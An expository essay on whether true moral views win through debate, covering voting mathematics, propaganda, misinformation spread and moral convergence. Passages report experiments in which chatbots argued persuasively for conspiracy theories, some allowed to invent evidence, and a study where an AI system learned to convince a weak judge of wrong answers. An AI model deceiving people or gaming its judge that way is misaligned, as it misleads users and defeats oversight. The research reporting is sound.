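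With 101 voters, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are. If each voter is right with probability p, the chance of this is the sum, for every k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. At p = 0.55 the chance is about 84 per cent, since on average 55 or 56 voters will be right, which is more than the 51 needed. With 1,001 voters and the same p, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

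The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are each slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter has a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and a larger group does even worse. Whether voting favours correct moral views therefore depends on whether people are already more likely to be right than wrong, which they probably aren't about slavery in a society that takes it for granted.

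The theorem also requires voters to make their mistakes independently. If the 101 voters copy five commentators in roughly equal numbers, and each commentator is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 59 per cent of the time, because the vote combines just five independent opinions.

Shared evidence can also make a majority less reliable, even when nobody copies anyone. Suppose that on 70 per cent of questions the evidence is helpful and each voter has a 70 per cent chance of being right, while on the other 30 per cent it is misleading and each has only a 20 per cent chance. An average voter is still right 55 per cent of the time. But the majority is almost always right on the helpful questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right about 70 per cent of the time, instead of the 84 per cent it would reach if voters erred independently. Adding voters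 will not improve on that. People who grew up with the same moral prejudice are in this position whenever a question touches on it.

Debate can therefore make each member of a group more accurate while making the majority less accurate. Suppose that discussion raises each person's accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent, but also leads everyone to follow one of five persuasive speakers, each of whom is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority's accuracy then falls from 84 to 68 per cent. If people had made the same individual gains but still judged independently, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

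### Misleading people with genuine results

A dishonest competitor can mislead people without making up evidence. The philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner showed this with a simulation in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, which they wrote with the tobacco industry in mind. In the simulation, scientists compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. They run small trials, share the results with one another and update their beliefs. Policymakers run no trials and rely on what they hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist.

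A propagandist can mislead policymakers by passing on only the real results in which a new treatment happened to do badly. The scientists, who see all of one another's results, can settle on the truth while the policymakers become confident of the opposite. Misleading people with a selection of true statements is called paltering, and a fact-checker who looked at each statement separately would find nothing false.

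Most of the results a propagandist can use come from small studies. If the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time, it will, by chance, succeed in fewer than half of the patients in about 26 per cent of ten-patient trials. This falls to about 13 per cent of trials with 100 patients and less than one in a thousand trials with 1,000. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner likewise found that a few large studies protect policymakers better than many small ones.

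Their policymakers take every result at face value, but real ones might learn not to. Someone who knows that a lobbyist reports only favourable trials should ask how many others there were. But she has to know who is choosing the evidence, and the tobacco companies deliberately funded bodies that looked independent. Selecting evidence is even easier in a moral debate. An opponent of a reform can tell one true story after another about people it has hurt, and listeners have no complete set of trials to check them against.

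False claims may also spread more easily than true ones. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, each made up of an original post and all its reposts. They used the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations to classify the rumours as true or false. People were 70 per cent more likely to repost false rumours, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both at about the same rate, so humans were responsible for the difference.

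Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021 and found that true and false stories passed through chains of almost the same length when their cascades were the same size. Many readers had concluded from the longer chains of false stories that they spread differently from true ones, but larger cascades tend to have longer chains whatever they contain. The false stories still reached more people, which Juul and Ugander could explain by supposing that each person who saw one was slightly more likely to pass it on.

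A slight difference of this kind can greatly change how far a claim spreads. If each post leads to an average of 0.90 further posts, the average cascade contains 10 posts in all. If each leads to an average of 0.95, an increase of less than 6 per cent, the average cascade contains 20.

But people often repost things they don't believe, and the study did not measure how many minds changed. Its main sample also included only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to check, although Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found a similar pattern in a separate sample that fact-checkers had not chosen. Nobody could run the same study on moral claims, because no organisation can certify which ones are true. The results are mostly evidence against the hope that truth will win when people pass things on in seconds, and we can learn little from them about what happens when two people argue for an hour.

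### Marcuse and unequal attention

In *Repressive Tolerance* (1965), the philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued that free debate in an unequal society favours those who already have power. In his view, a few owners control the press and broadcasting, and they help shape how people judge new arguments. Dissenters may speak, but people find their views eccentric before considering them. He thought treating all sides equally under these conditions protected the existing order, and he wanted society to stop tolerating right-wing movements.

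Many supporters of free speech accept much of the complaint. Emerson Sykes, a lawyer whom FIRE quotes, says that structural imbalances of power distort the market in ideas as they do the market in goods, and that neither truth nor justice is inevitable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Freedom from the Marketplace of Speech* adds that a "free market" in speech leaves people subject to private coercion, which depends on property and contract laws that the state enforces.

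A false argument could persuade more people than a true one if it gets more attention. For example, if a true argument persuades 3 per cent of those who hear it and a false one persuades 2 per cent, the true one will persuade 30 people in an audience of 1,000, but the false one will persuade 60 in an audience of 3,000.

Marcuse's remedy doesn't follow from this, and his own diagnosis counts against it. If the powerful already control what people hear, they are also the most likely to control any new system for deciding whom to silence. A weak movement with correct values would be an early target. His argument is a much better reason to widen access, so that the true argument also reaches 3,000 people and wins 90 of them. The philosopher Robert Mark Simpson wants to replace the image of a marketplace with that of a connected city, where people have many ways to communicate, just as they have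 many ways to get around a good city. He worries less about censors than about everyone having to use the same few kinds of platform. A variety of platforms would not make anyone listen, but it would make it harder for one owner to decide who gets heard.

### The conditions, and how moral claims fare

Most moral arguments combine a factual premise (e.g. that hens feel pain) with a value judgement (e.g. that their pain matters as much as ours). Debate about the factual premise can meet most of the conditions that help truth to win, but debate about the value judgement is less likely to meet them.

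| Condition that helps truth to win | Do moral claims meet it? |
|---|---|
| Listeners want the truth more than comfort or approval | Rarely. Accepting a moral truth may mean giving up money, habits or friends, and other people often bear the cost of the error. |
| Listeners can check the evidence | Rarely for judgements of value, often for factual premises. |
| Speakers pay a price for misleading people | Rarely for judgements of value. People can expose an invented statistic, but not an exaggerated moral weight in the same way. |
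| Whatever the truth is, someone able to speak wants it known | Sometimes. Victims who can speak will press their case, but animals and future people cannot. |
| Listeners notice what a speaker has left out | Sometimes. It depends on whether they know who chose the evidence. |
| Each person is more likely to be right than wrong | Unknown. Past agreement on slavery suggests that people can fail badly. |
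| People make their mistakes independently | Rarely. Members of a society tend to absorb the same moral assumptions in childhood. |
| Rival views get comparable attention | Rarely for new or unpopular views, though wider access can change this. |

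## Methods of persuasion that work better for true claims

Even where most of those conditions fail, an advocate can choose how she argues. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander divided methods into symmetric ones, which work equally well for any cause, and asymmetric ones, which work better for people who are right. He was replying to journalists who had concluded that facts don't change minds and that their side needed better stories.

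Force is Alexander's clearest example of a symmetric method. People with good values may win a war because they have more supporters, but then the victory is due to whatever attracted those supporters. Rhetoric is symmetric too, since Martin Luther King and Hitler could both move a crowd. Film is also symmetric. A health agency can make a touching documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, Alexander expects audiences to find both films convincing, whatever the facts. He would still use symmetric methods because his opponents will, but he thinks a side that relies on them can win only by luck.

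Careful debate is different, in his view, because the side that is right can produce better evidence and better arguments. He sets five conditions for it. The two people must talk to each other, which rules out publishing articles the other side won't read. Both must have chosen to take part, hoping to get something out of it. They must respect each other and accept that either could be mistaken. They must be away from any audience that rewards quick put-downs, and able to look up simple facts. They must agree on the question and stick to it. Our campaigner and farmer might manage all this in an hour at his kitchen table, but probably not on television.

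Alexander admits that the method is slow, doesn't scale, and works only on people who argue in good faith and can follow the issues. He compares it to psychotherapy, where a patient who is sure that everybody hates her may take months to begin doubting it. When he published a case against voting for Donald Trump, several Trump supporters replied that it was the best they had read and had shifted some of their views, but that they would vote for Trump anyway. Those replies are weak evidence that argument moves people, because he selected them from comments by people who had chosen to read his blog.

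He also explains why opponents might agree to a method that favours the truth. In his example, a psychiatrist called Sally has a patient who believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. He is too powerful for her to safely force treatment on him, so she suggests that they both take the same drug. He agrees because he expects it to cure her. An advocate who proposes a fair debate is making the same kind of offer, and she may turn out to be the one who is mistaken.

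Some methods of persuasion work better for people who are wrong, a warning that Ravid attributes to Davis Kingsley in *Asymmetric Weapons*. A timed debate might be an example, if the true answer takes ten minutes to explain and the false one takes ten seconds.

### How a small advantage grows

Some algebra makes the claim more exact. Let x be the share of a population that holds the true view, and suppose that people meet at random. Let a be the monthly rate at which holders of the true view convert the others on contact, and b the rate at which the others convert them. Nobody changes sides without meeting someone from the other side, and the number of such meetings is proportional to x(1 − x). So x changes at the rate

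dx/dt = a·x(1 − x) − b·x(1 − x) = (a − b)·x(1 − x).

If a = 0.03 and b = 0.02 in a town of 10,000 where 1,000 people hold the true view, then 27 people adopt it in a month and 18 abandon it, for a net gain of nine.

The odds of the true view are x/(1 − x), the number who hold it divided by the number who don't. Dividing the equation by x(1 − x) gives the rate of change of their logarithm:

d/dt ln[x/(1 − x)] = a − b.

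The log-odds therefore rise every month by a constant amount, the conversion advantage. At 10 per cent the log-odds are ln(1/9), or about −2.2, and at 50 per cent they are zero. With an advantage of 0.01 a month, the true view takes 220 months, or about 18 years, to grow from 10 per cent of the population to 50 per cent, and another 18 years to reach 90 per cent. Reaching 50 per cent takes 38 years from a start of 1 per cent, and 115 years from a start of one person in a million.

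If both sides make equally moving films, which add 0.05 to each side's conversion rate, the advantage becomes (a + 0.05) − (b + 0.05), which is still a − b. The films change many minds in both directions without affecting the trend. But if only the rivals can afford films, the advantage drops from 0.01 to −0.04, and the true view shrinks from 10 per cent of the population to 1 per cent in five years. This is why Alexander would not give up symmetric methods unilaterally.

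A change that multiplies both rates by the same factor also multiplies the gap between them. If the two sides talk to each other twice as often, a, b and the gap all double, so whichever view already has the advantage spreads faster, whether it is true or false. If people instead mostly mix with those who agree with them and meet the other side half as often, that view spreads more slowly, and the 18 years become 37.

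The equation also assumes a large population, and luck matters much more when only a few people hold a view. At the rates above, a lone believer is one and a half times as likely to make a convert as to be converted herself, but her view has a two in three chance (b/a) of eventually dying out. With ten believers, the chance is (2/3)^10, or less than 2 per cent.

Real conversion rates vary over time, and some people never change their minds, so the 18-year figure is only an illustration. Still, a useful advantage may be hard to notice, because the true view would grow from 10 per cent to only about 11 in its first year.

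### AI that argues for and against conspiracy theories

A researcher can test whether a method of persuasion works better for true claims by having equally skilled persuaders argue for true and false claims to similar listeners. AI chatbots make this fairly easy. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans.

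Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 0 to 100 scale. They then exchanged messages with a chatbot, usually for five to ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments they told it it could invent evidence. Their fact-checking software rated 91 per cent of the theories false and only 2 per cent true, so a chatbot arguing against a theory nearly always argued for the correct conclusion.

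Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In Study 2, which used the ordinary GPT-4o with safeguards, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The safeguards made almost no difference because the chatbot tried to promote the theory 97 per cent of the time in both studies. A conversation with an AI system that is free to lie therefore persuades people about as well of false claims as of true ones, at least if they start out undecided. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy higher for argument quality and new information.

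Very large changes in belief were more often towards the truth, a difference the averages don't show. In Study 1, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing changes this large. But some of the gap could come from the scale. The average participant started at 55, and someone who starts above 60 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by that much.

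Corrections worked well. After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. In Study 1 this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to almost six points below its level before the first conversation. In Study 4 the participants who had heard the case against their theory also had a correction session, which left the effect of that case intact. These conditions were close to ideal, since the correction came within minutes and the researchers admitted the deception. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never see a correction.

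In Study 3, the researchers kept the ordinary GPT-4o but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy, belief rose by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than before. When it argued against one, belief fell by 11.0 points, not statistically different from the earlier studies. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 23 to 6 per cent.

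Part of the drop came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to promote the theory but didn't. It often started laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But where the chatbot followed its instructions, it still had only 64 per cent of the effect that the ordinary GPT-4o had in Study 2. Having to be accurate hardly limits someone defending a true claim, who has plenty of accurate things to say. Costello and colleagues label the Study 3 results exploratory because they did not preregister that study separately, although they changed only the instructions from Study 2.

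The remaining 4.6 points seem to come largely from paltering. Someone who wanted to suggest that the Moon landings were fake could point out that NASA lost its original tapes of the first one, and that the flag seems to wave in the footage. Both statements are true, but they mislead if the speaker leaves out that recordings of the broadcast survive and that the astronauts were twisting the flagpole. Costello and colleagues found that even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted conspiracies, belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. A rule against paltering would have to require speakers to include the facts that count against them, and somebody would have to decide which facts those are.

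Study 4 compared four of the most advanced models of the time, again with permission to invent evidence. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in them by 23.2 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the same instructions but usually refused or argued the opposite, so it lowered belief by 14.0 points. Of the three models that mostly complied, Claude was the most persuasive and made the smallest share of false claims, at 41 per cent compared with 82 for Grok and 89 for Gemini. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result shows that a model doesn't have to lie more to mislead people more.

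Participants in Study 4 also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to publish it. After hearing the case against their theory, the share who would probably publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. The case for the theory had much less effect. Even with Claude and Grok, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, and that rise could have been due to chance. Hearing the case against a theory made people less willing to promote it even when their belief in it hadn't fallen, perhaps because they worried about their reputation. Views spread through what people say to one another, so this reluctance could matter more in the long run than a change in private belief.

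The result is hard to reconcile with what Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found on Twitter, where people reposted false rumours more often than true ones. Writing a post for a researcher takes more thought than pressing a repost button, and people may not do what they say they would. If thinking for a minute made the difference, true claims will have the smallest advantage where sharing is easiest.

Instructing an AI system to be accurate comes close to what Alexander was looking for, since it weakened the case for conspiracies but not the case against them. The instruction works only if the people running the system choose to give it, however. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will leave it out and use a model that will argue for the theory.

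### Two AI systems and a judge

The participants in these experiments heard one side at a time. AI researchers have also tested what happens when people hear both sides, because they hope debate will help people supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who could be a person or a weaker AI system. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

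*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debates between AI systems help judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters can read and the judges cannot. Human judges chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer in half the cases, and 88 per cent after a debate. The researchers then used an AI judge and made the debaters and advisers more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and keep the most convincing. This made the judge more accurate when an equally skilled opponent could reply, but less accurate when a lone adviser argued unopposed.

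The debaters in that experiment could quote the story, and software showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without this software, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

Real judges also start with opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The sceptics gained as much from debate as the others did, but they also improved with a single adviser, and for them the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant.

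Debate helped judges with mainstream views mainly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. According to rates calculated from the published percentages, judges corrected a wrong answer 43 per cent of the time after a debate and 42 per cent after hearing a single adviser, but they abandoned a right answer only 13 per cent of the time after a debate, against 36 per cent with an adviser. This was a clear gain for people who were right about two-thirds of the time to begin with. If the same rates held for everyone, though, someone who was already right more than about 76 per cent of the time would become less accurate by listening to debates.

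Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without giving debaters private text or a tool for verifying quotations. Earlier experiments without such advantages had produced mixed results. They asked human judges about scientific developments that few of them knew much about, such as supersonic aircraft. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The gain is large partly because the judges started below chance, and 57.6 per cent is not much better than tossing a coin. Accuracy was higher, at 65.3 per cent, when groups voted after the debate and confident members' votes counted for more. When groups discussed the question instead, the discussion added nothing to the gain from the debate.

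Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often (16.5 per cent of the time) than wrong ones (8.6 per cent). In panels of different models, they gave up right answers less often (11.1 per cent) than wrong ones (27.8 per cent). Copies of one model presumably make the same mistakes, as Condorcet's voters do when they all follow the same few commentators.

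An opponent can help a judge reject false claims, unless the opponent can win by exploiting the judge's biases. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI system to solve maths problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. Without a critic, the system learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its true accuracy fell. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But in early trials the critic's replies kept getting longer, and because the judge favoured long answers, the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers fixed this by limiting critics to 150 words or fewer, which also stopped them from explaining complicated errors properly.

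The critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues, whom Kenton and colleagues cite, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four games in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones. Debate did best, but all four worked less well as the stronger system improved.

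Nearly all these experiments used questions with checkable answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and, before each debate, recorded which side each AI system favoured. The systems argued more persuasively for that side. If AI systems have absorbed a moral error from the people who wrote their training data, a debate between them may well favour the error.

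### When reasoning favours the wrong side

Two years after his first essay, Alexander wondered whether reasoning might itself be an asymmetric method that sometimes favours the wrong side. He had been reading the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book on useful knowledge that no individual ever worked out. Alexander's review, *Book Review: The Secret Of Our Success*, describes how hunter-gatherers in Tierra del Fuego smooth the feathers for their arrows with water and saliva, then lash them to the shaft with sinew from a guanaco's back. A visitor who demanded a reason for each step might win every argument and so leave them with worse arrows.

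*Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) describes how people with good reasons can still lose arguments. Many autistic people flap their hands or make other repeated movements, and few can say why. Alexander says a psychiatrist can easily get them to admit in an argument that the movements do more harm than good, but they then avoid the psychiatrist and carry on. They have a good reason but don't know what it is. In other cases, people know the reason but it takes too long to explain. Alexander thinks that paying members of Congress a million dollars a year would cost each American about two dollars and would soon pay for itself through better decisions. He expects that on Twitter someone would ask why he wants to make millionaires richer while single mothers starve, and he would lose the argument.

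Alexander calls a question an epistemic trap if studying it leads people further from the truth until they have studied it a great deal. His example is socialism in Britain around 1900. He says that the more someone knew about economics and society, the more likely they were to be a socialist, and that the first good arguments against central planning came 25 years later. Many poorer people opposed socialism anyway, for the sake of king, country or God. Alexander thinks events proved them right, though he admits they may have been right by luck. His example also shows that reasoning can eventually correct the error, since he relies on later economists and the history of communism to decide who was right.

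A trap of this kind makes the conversion advantage negative for a time. Suppose 10 per cent of people hold the true view at first, and its advantage is −0.01 a month for ten years, until someone finds the argument that raises it to +0.01. The view's share falls to about 3 per cent in those ten years and takes another ten to return to 10 per cent. It therefore reaches half after 38 years, instead of the 18 it would have taken with an advantage of +0.01 from the start.

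Alexander still thinks people should reason about traditions and try to improve them. He advises them to find out what a tradition is for before abolishing it, to try changes on a small scale first, and to leave unpopular ideas alone for a while in case their supporters find better arguments. He notes that astronomers tolerated the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun when it explained less than the old theory. Our campaigner might need similar patience from the public, but she has less reason to defer to tradition herself. Alexander points out that cultures may have taken up eating meat because it was nourishing, and that what happened to the animals had no effect on whether the habit spread.

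### Adversarial collaboration, checkable sources and bets

One practical technique for arguing in a way that favours the truth is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design and carry out a study together. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported that correcting people's false beliefs could make them hold those beliefs more firmly. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tried to repeat the finding and got the opposite result. All four then planned a larger study, and each checked the results independently. They found that corrections generally don't backfire. Alexander suggests that two journalists who disagree could likewise write a joint article that includes only what both approve.

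Paltering (misleading people with true statements) is difficult in a joint study because each side will object when the other leaves out an inconvenient fact. But the work takes months and requires an opponent who is willing to risk being wrong in public. The two sides may also agree to leave out a fact that neither likes.

Providing checkable sources takes much less effort, and an advocate can do it without anyone's cooperation. Readers can use the sources to catch invented evidence, but sources do little to prevent paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. They work best when an opponent has read them too and can quote the parts the advocate left out, as the debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment could.

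Alexander also recommends bets and prediction markets, where people trade on what will happen. A bet makes it expensive to exaggerate one's confidence. Suppose the campaigner offers the farmer £100 at even odds that hens in a new kind of barn will break fewer bones next year. She gains £60 on average if she has an 80 per cent chance of being right, but loses £40 on average if she is bluffing and her chance is only 30 per cent. A rich organisation might accept that loss to look confident, so the stakes have to be large enough to matter to the bettor. Bets also need a settlement date and a referee both sides accept, so they suit factual premises better than value judgements.

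## Whether argument and reflection lead people to correct values

Bets and checkable sources help mainly with the factual part of a moral argument. Whether debate can also help with the rest depends on why people disagree about values and what happens to their disagreements when they think harder.

### Which parts of a disagreement argument can reach

The philosopher James Rachels argued for vegetarianism on the grounds that modern meat production makes animals suffer a great deal and that our enjoyment of the taste doesn't justify this suffering. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) summarises his argument.

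A shopper may reject this because she has her facts wrong. She might think that most American pigs and chickens live outdoors, when nearly all of them spend their whole lives in factory farms. Evidence can correct her, and that may be enough to change her mind if she already thought that taste couldn't justify serious suffering.

Another shopper knows the facts but holds beliefs that conflict. He thinks hurting a dog for fun is wrong because the fun doesn't justify the pain, yet he eats bacon. If he can't name a difference between dogs and pigs that he thinks matters, he has to change something. An argument can show him the conflict without settling which belief he should drop, so he might give up bacon, or he might decide that hurting dogs is less bad than he had thought.

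Some differences would remain after all of this. Suppose the campaigner counts a hen's pain at a tenth of the same pain in a human, and the farmer counts it at a ten-thousandth. If a barn causes hens 100 units of pain for every unit of pleasure it gives people who eat the eggs, she will think the harm is ten times the benefit, and he will think it is a hundredth. They could agree on every fact and both be consistent. Research on hens' brains might bring them closer if they really disagree about how much hens feel, but not if they disagree about how much a hen's feelings count.

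It is often hard to tell whether people disagree about values or about facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in their essay for Forethought that two people may argue about euthanasia as if they had different values when they only expect different results from legalising it. A disagreement about values can also look like one about facts. Someone may defend eating meat on grounds of health, hear a good reply, and move on to tradition, because neither was his real reason. The only real test is to correct any factual errors and see whether the disagreement goes away.

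### Why today's agreement may not last

A surprising number of people who read MacAskill and Moorhouse's drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less optimistic, although people with very different outlooks already agree about a great deal.

Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful whatever else a person wants. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. They would want different things once they had the technology to shape lives in detail. The first might work towards undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly have preferences, and the second would think that a poor life.

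People also agree to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president said he had received a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. They may well be right, but the Church changed its position in response to federal power, so the change is weak evidence of where reflection leads.

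Moral progress is uncertain evidence that argument and reflection lead people to correct values. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved over the past few centuries, and the World Values Survey suggests that countries become broadly more liberal as they grow richer. But people with modern values will naturally think that history has been heading the right way. Forethought also lists possible causes of the trend other than argument. The trend may have been an accident, so that values would now be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. Liberal societies may have done better economically, an advantage that could disappear if machines did all the work. Or countries may have copied one another to make trade easier and war less likely. Argument could have contributed in each case, but none of these explanations requires it.

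The record also looks worse on some moral views than on others. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness across everyone who ever lives, may regret that families have shrunk. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

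Finally, people agree on moral questions partly because they have reflected on them so little. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart.

This assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. If they take one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically be about 100 metres from where they started after 10,000 steps. If each step also takes them 1 per cent of the way towards some fixed point, they will typically end up about seven metres from that point, however long they walk. A very weak pull is therefore enough to bring people together in the end. But after only ten steps, walkers with and without the pull will have spread out by about three metres, so if we have only just begun to reflect,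 we can't tell from our present agreement whether there is a pull.

### If there are moral truths

A moral realist could expect argument and reflection to lead people to correct values because those values are true. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that widespread agreement is more likely if realism is true, but they expect the correct view to strike most people as very weird and even alien. People might then learn what is right and not want to do it.

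Philosophers disagree about how closely moral belief and motivation are connected. Internalists think anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong will be at least somewhat averse to it. If they are right, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to find out what morality demands, much as they might avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe stealing is wrong without becoming any less inclined to steal. On their view, a whole society could agree about what is right without changing how it behaves.

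Studies of philosophy professors provide some evidence that people can believe something is wrong and still do it. Philosophers are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they report eating it at about the same rate, according to earlier research that Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite. An internalist could reply that the philosophers are motivated to avoid meat, but not strongly enough to change what they eat.

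The strangeness of the correct view may be less of an obstacle than MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose. They ask us to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. No argument would have convinced him in an afternoon, but his distant descendants gradually came to care about it. People may be able to reach a very strange view if they have enough time and each generation only has to accept the next step. Each step would have to appeal to people who couldn't yet see where it led.

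### If there are none

If there are no moral truths, any agreement on values has to come from people themselves. Antirealists who define correct values as the ones people would hold after ideal reflection can hope that everyone would reach the same values. Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that they would.

First, ethics leaves many choices open. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximise pleasure and minimise pain, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. People who aren't classical utilitarians would also have to agree on whether anything besides welfare matters, how to trade one good against another, and whether more of a good thing eventually adds less value.

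The second is that people would have to choose how to reflect. One person might trust her intuitions about cases and give up any theory that conflicts with them, while another might prefer a simple theory and give up intuitions that conflict with it. Others may not mind being inconsistent, or may refuse to follow an argument too far from where they began. An antirealist can't call any of these methods objectively wrong without giving up much of what made antirealism attractive.

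If there were 12 open questions with three reasonable answers each, there would be 3^12, or 531,441, possible sets of answers. If people were spread evenly across these sets, each person would agree on every question with fewer than two people in a million. People wouldn't be spread evenly, because they share a biology and much of their upbringing, and someone's answer to one question usually affects her answers to others. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think shared human preferences are still far too weak to lead people to the same set of answers.

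That objection applies most strongly to someone who wants the best possible future, because a single wrong answer could lose most of the value. It applies much less to an advocate with a limited aim, such as ending the caging of hens, because people who disagree about nearly all 12 questions could still agree on that.

### How much agreement is enough

Nobody knows how much moral disagreement would remain if people got their facts right and noticed their own contradictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that philosophy progresses slowly because human brains are badly suited to it, and that even the most celebrated philosophers can barely do it. Much more capable AI advisers might find arguments that no human would have thought of, and point out errors that people would recognise as soon as they saw them.

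Forethought grants that such advice would help people reason but doubts that they would all follow it to the same conclusion. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out their plans instead of whether the plans are misguided. Others might not care what they would conclude after reflection. For example, someone may buy his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he would see no reason to favour her over a stranger.

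Wealth might make people more willing to act on moral arguments. A second yacht adds less to its owner's life than the first, but saving a second person does as much good as saving the first, so very rich people with even a weak concern for others should eventually spend most of their money on helping them. So far they haven't, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at 5 per cent, and give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. Some people also have selfish or ideological desires that are never satisfied, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

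MacAskill and Moorhouse's own hope is more promising. If a correct minority can trade for most of what it wants, it may be enough to persuade one person in a million. Even this isn't guaranteed, because in the example with three answers to each question, about 1.9 people per million would have every answer right with 12 questions, and only 0.6 with 13.

The experiments below examine whether a single lesson or conversation can change what people value, and what about it caused the change. They can't show where millions of years of reflection would lead.

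### An hour on the ethics of meat

Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues ran what they believed was the first controlled experiment on whether ordinary philosophy classes change behaviour outside the laboratory. Two of the colleagues, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, a philosopher well known for defending vegetarianism, expected students to buy much less meat after studying the arguments against eating it. Schwitzgebel, who had found that professional ethicists behave no better than other people, expected no detectable change.

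One study enrolled 1,332 students from four large courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half of them read an article by Rachels about the ethics of eating meat, could watch an 11-minute video with factory-farm footage, and spent 50 minutes discussing the subject in small groups. The others did the same for an article by Singer about giving to charity. About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

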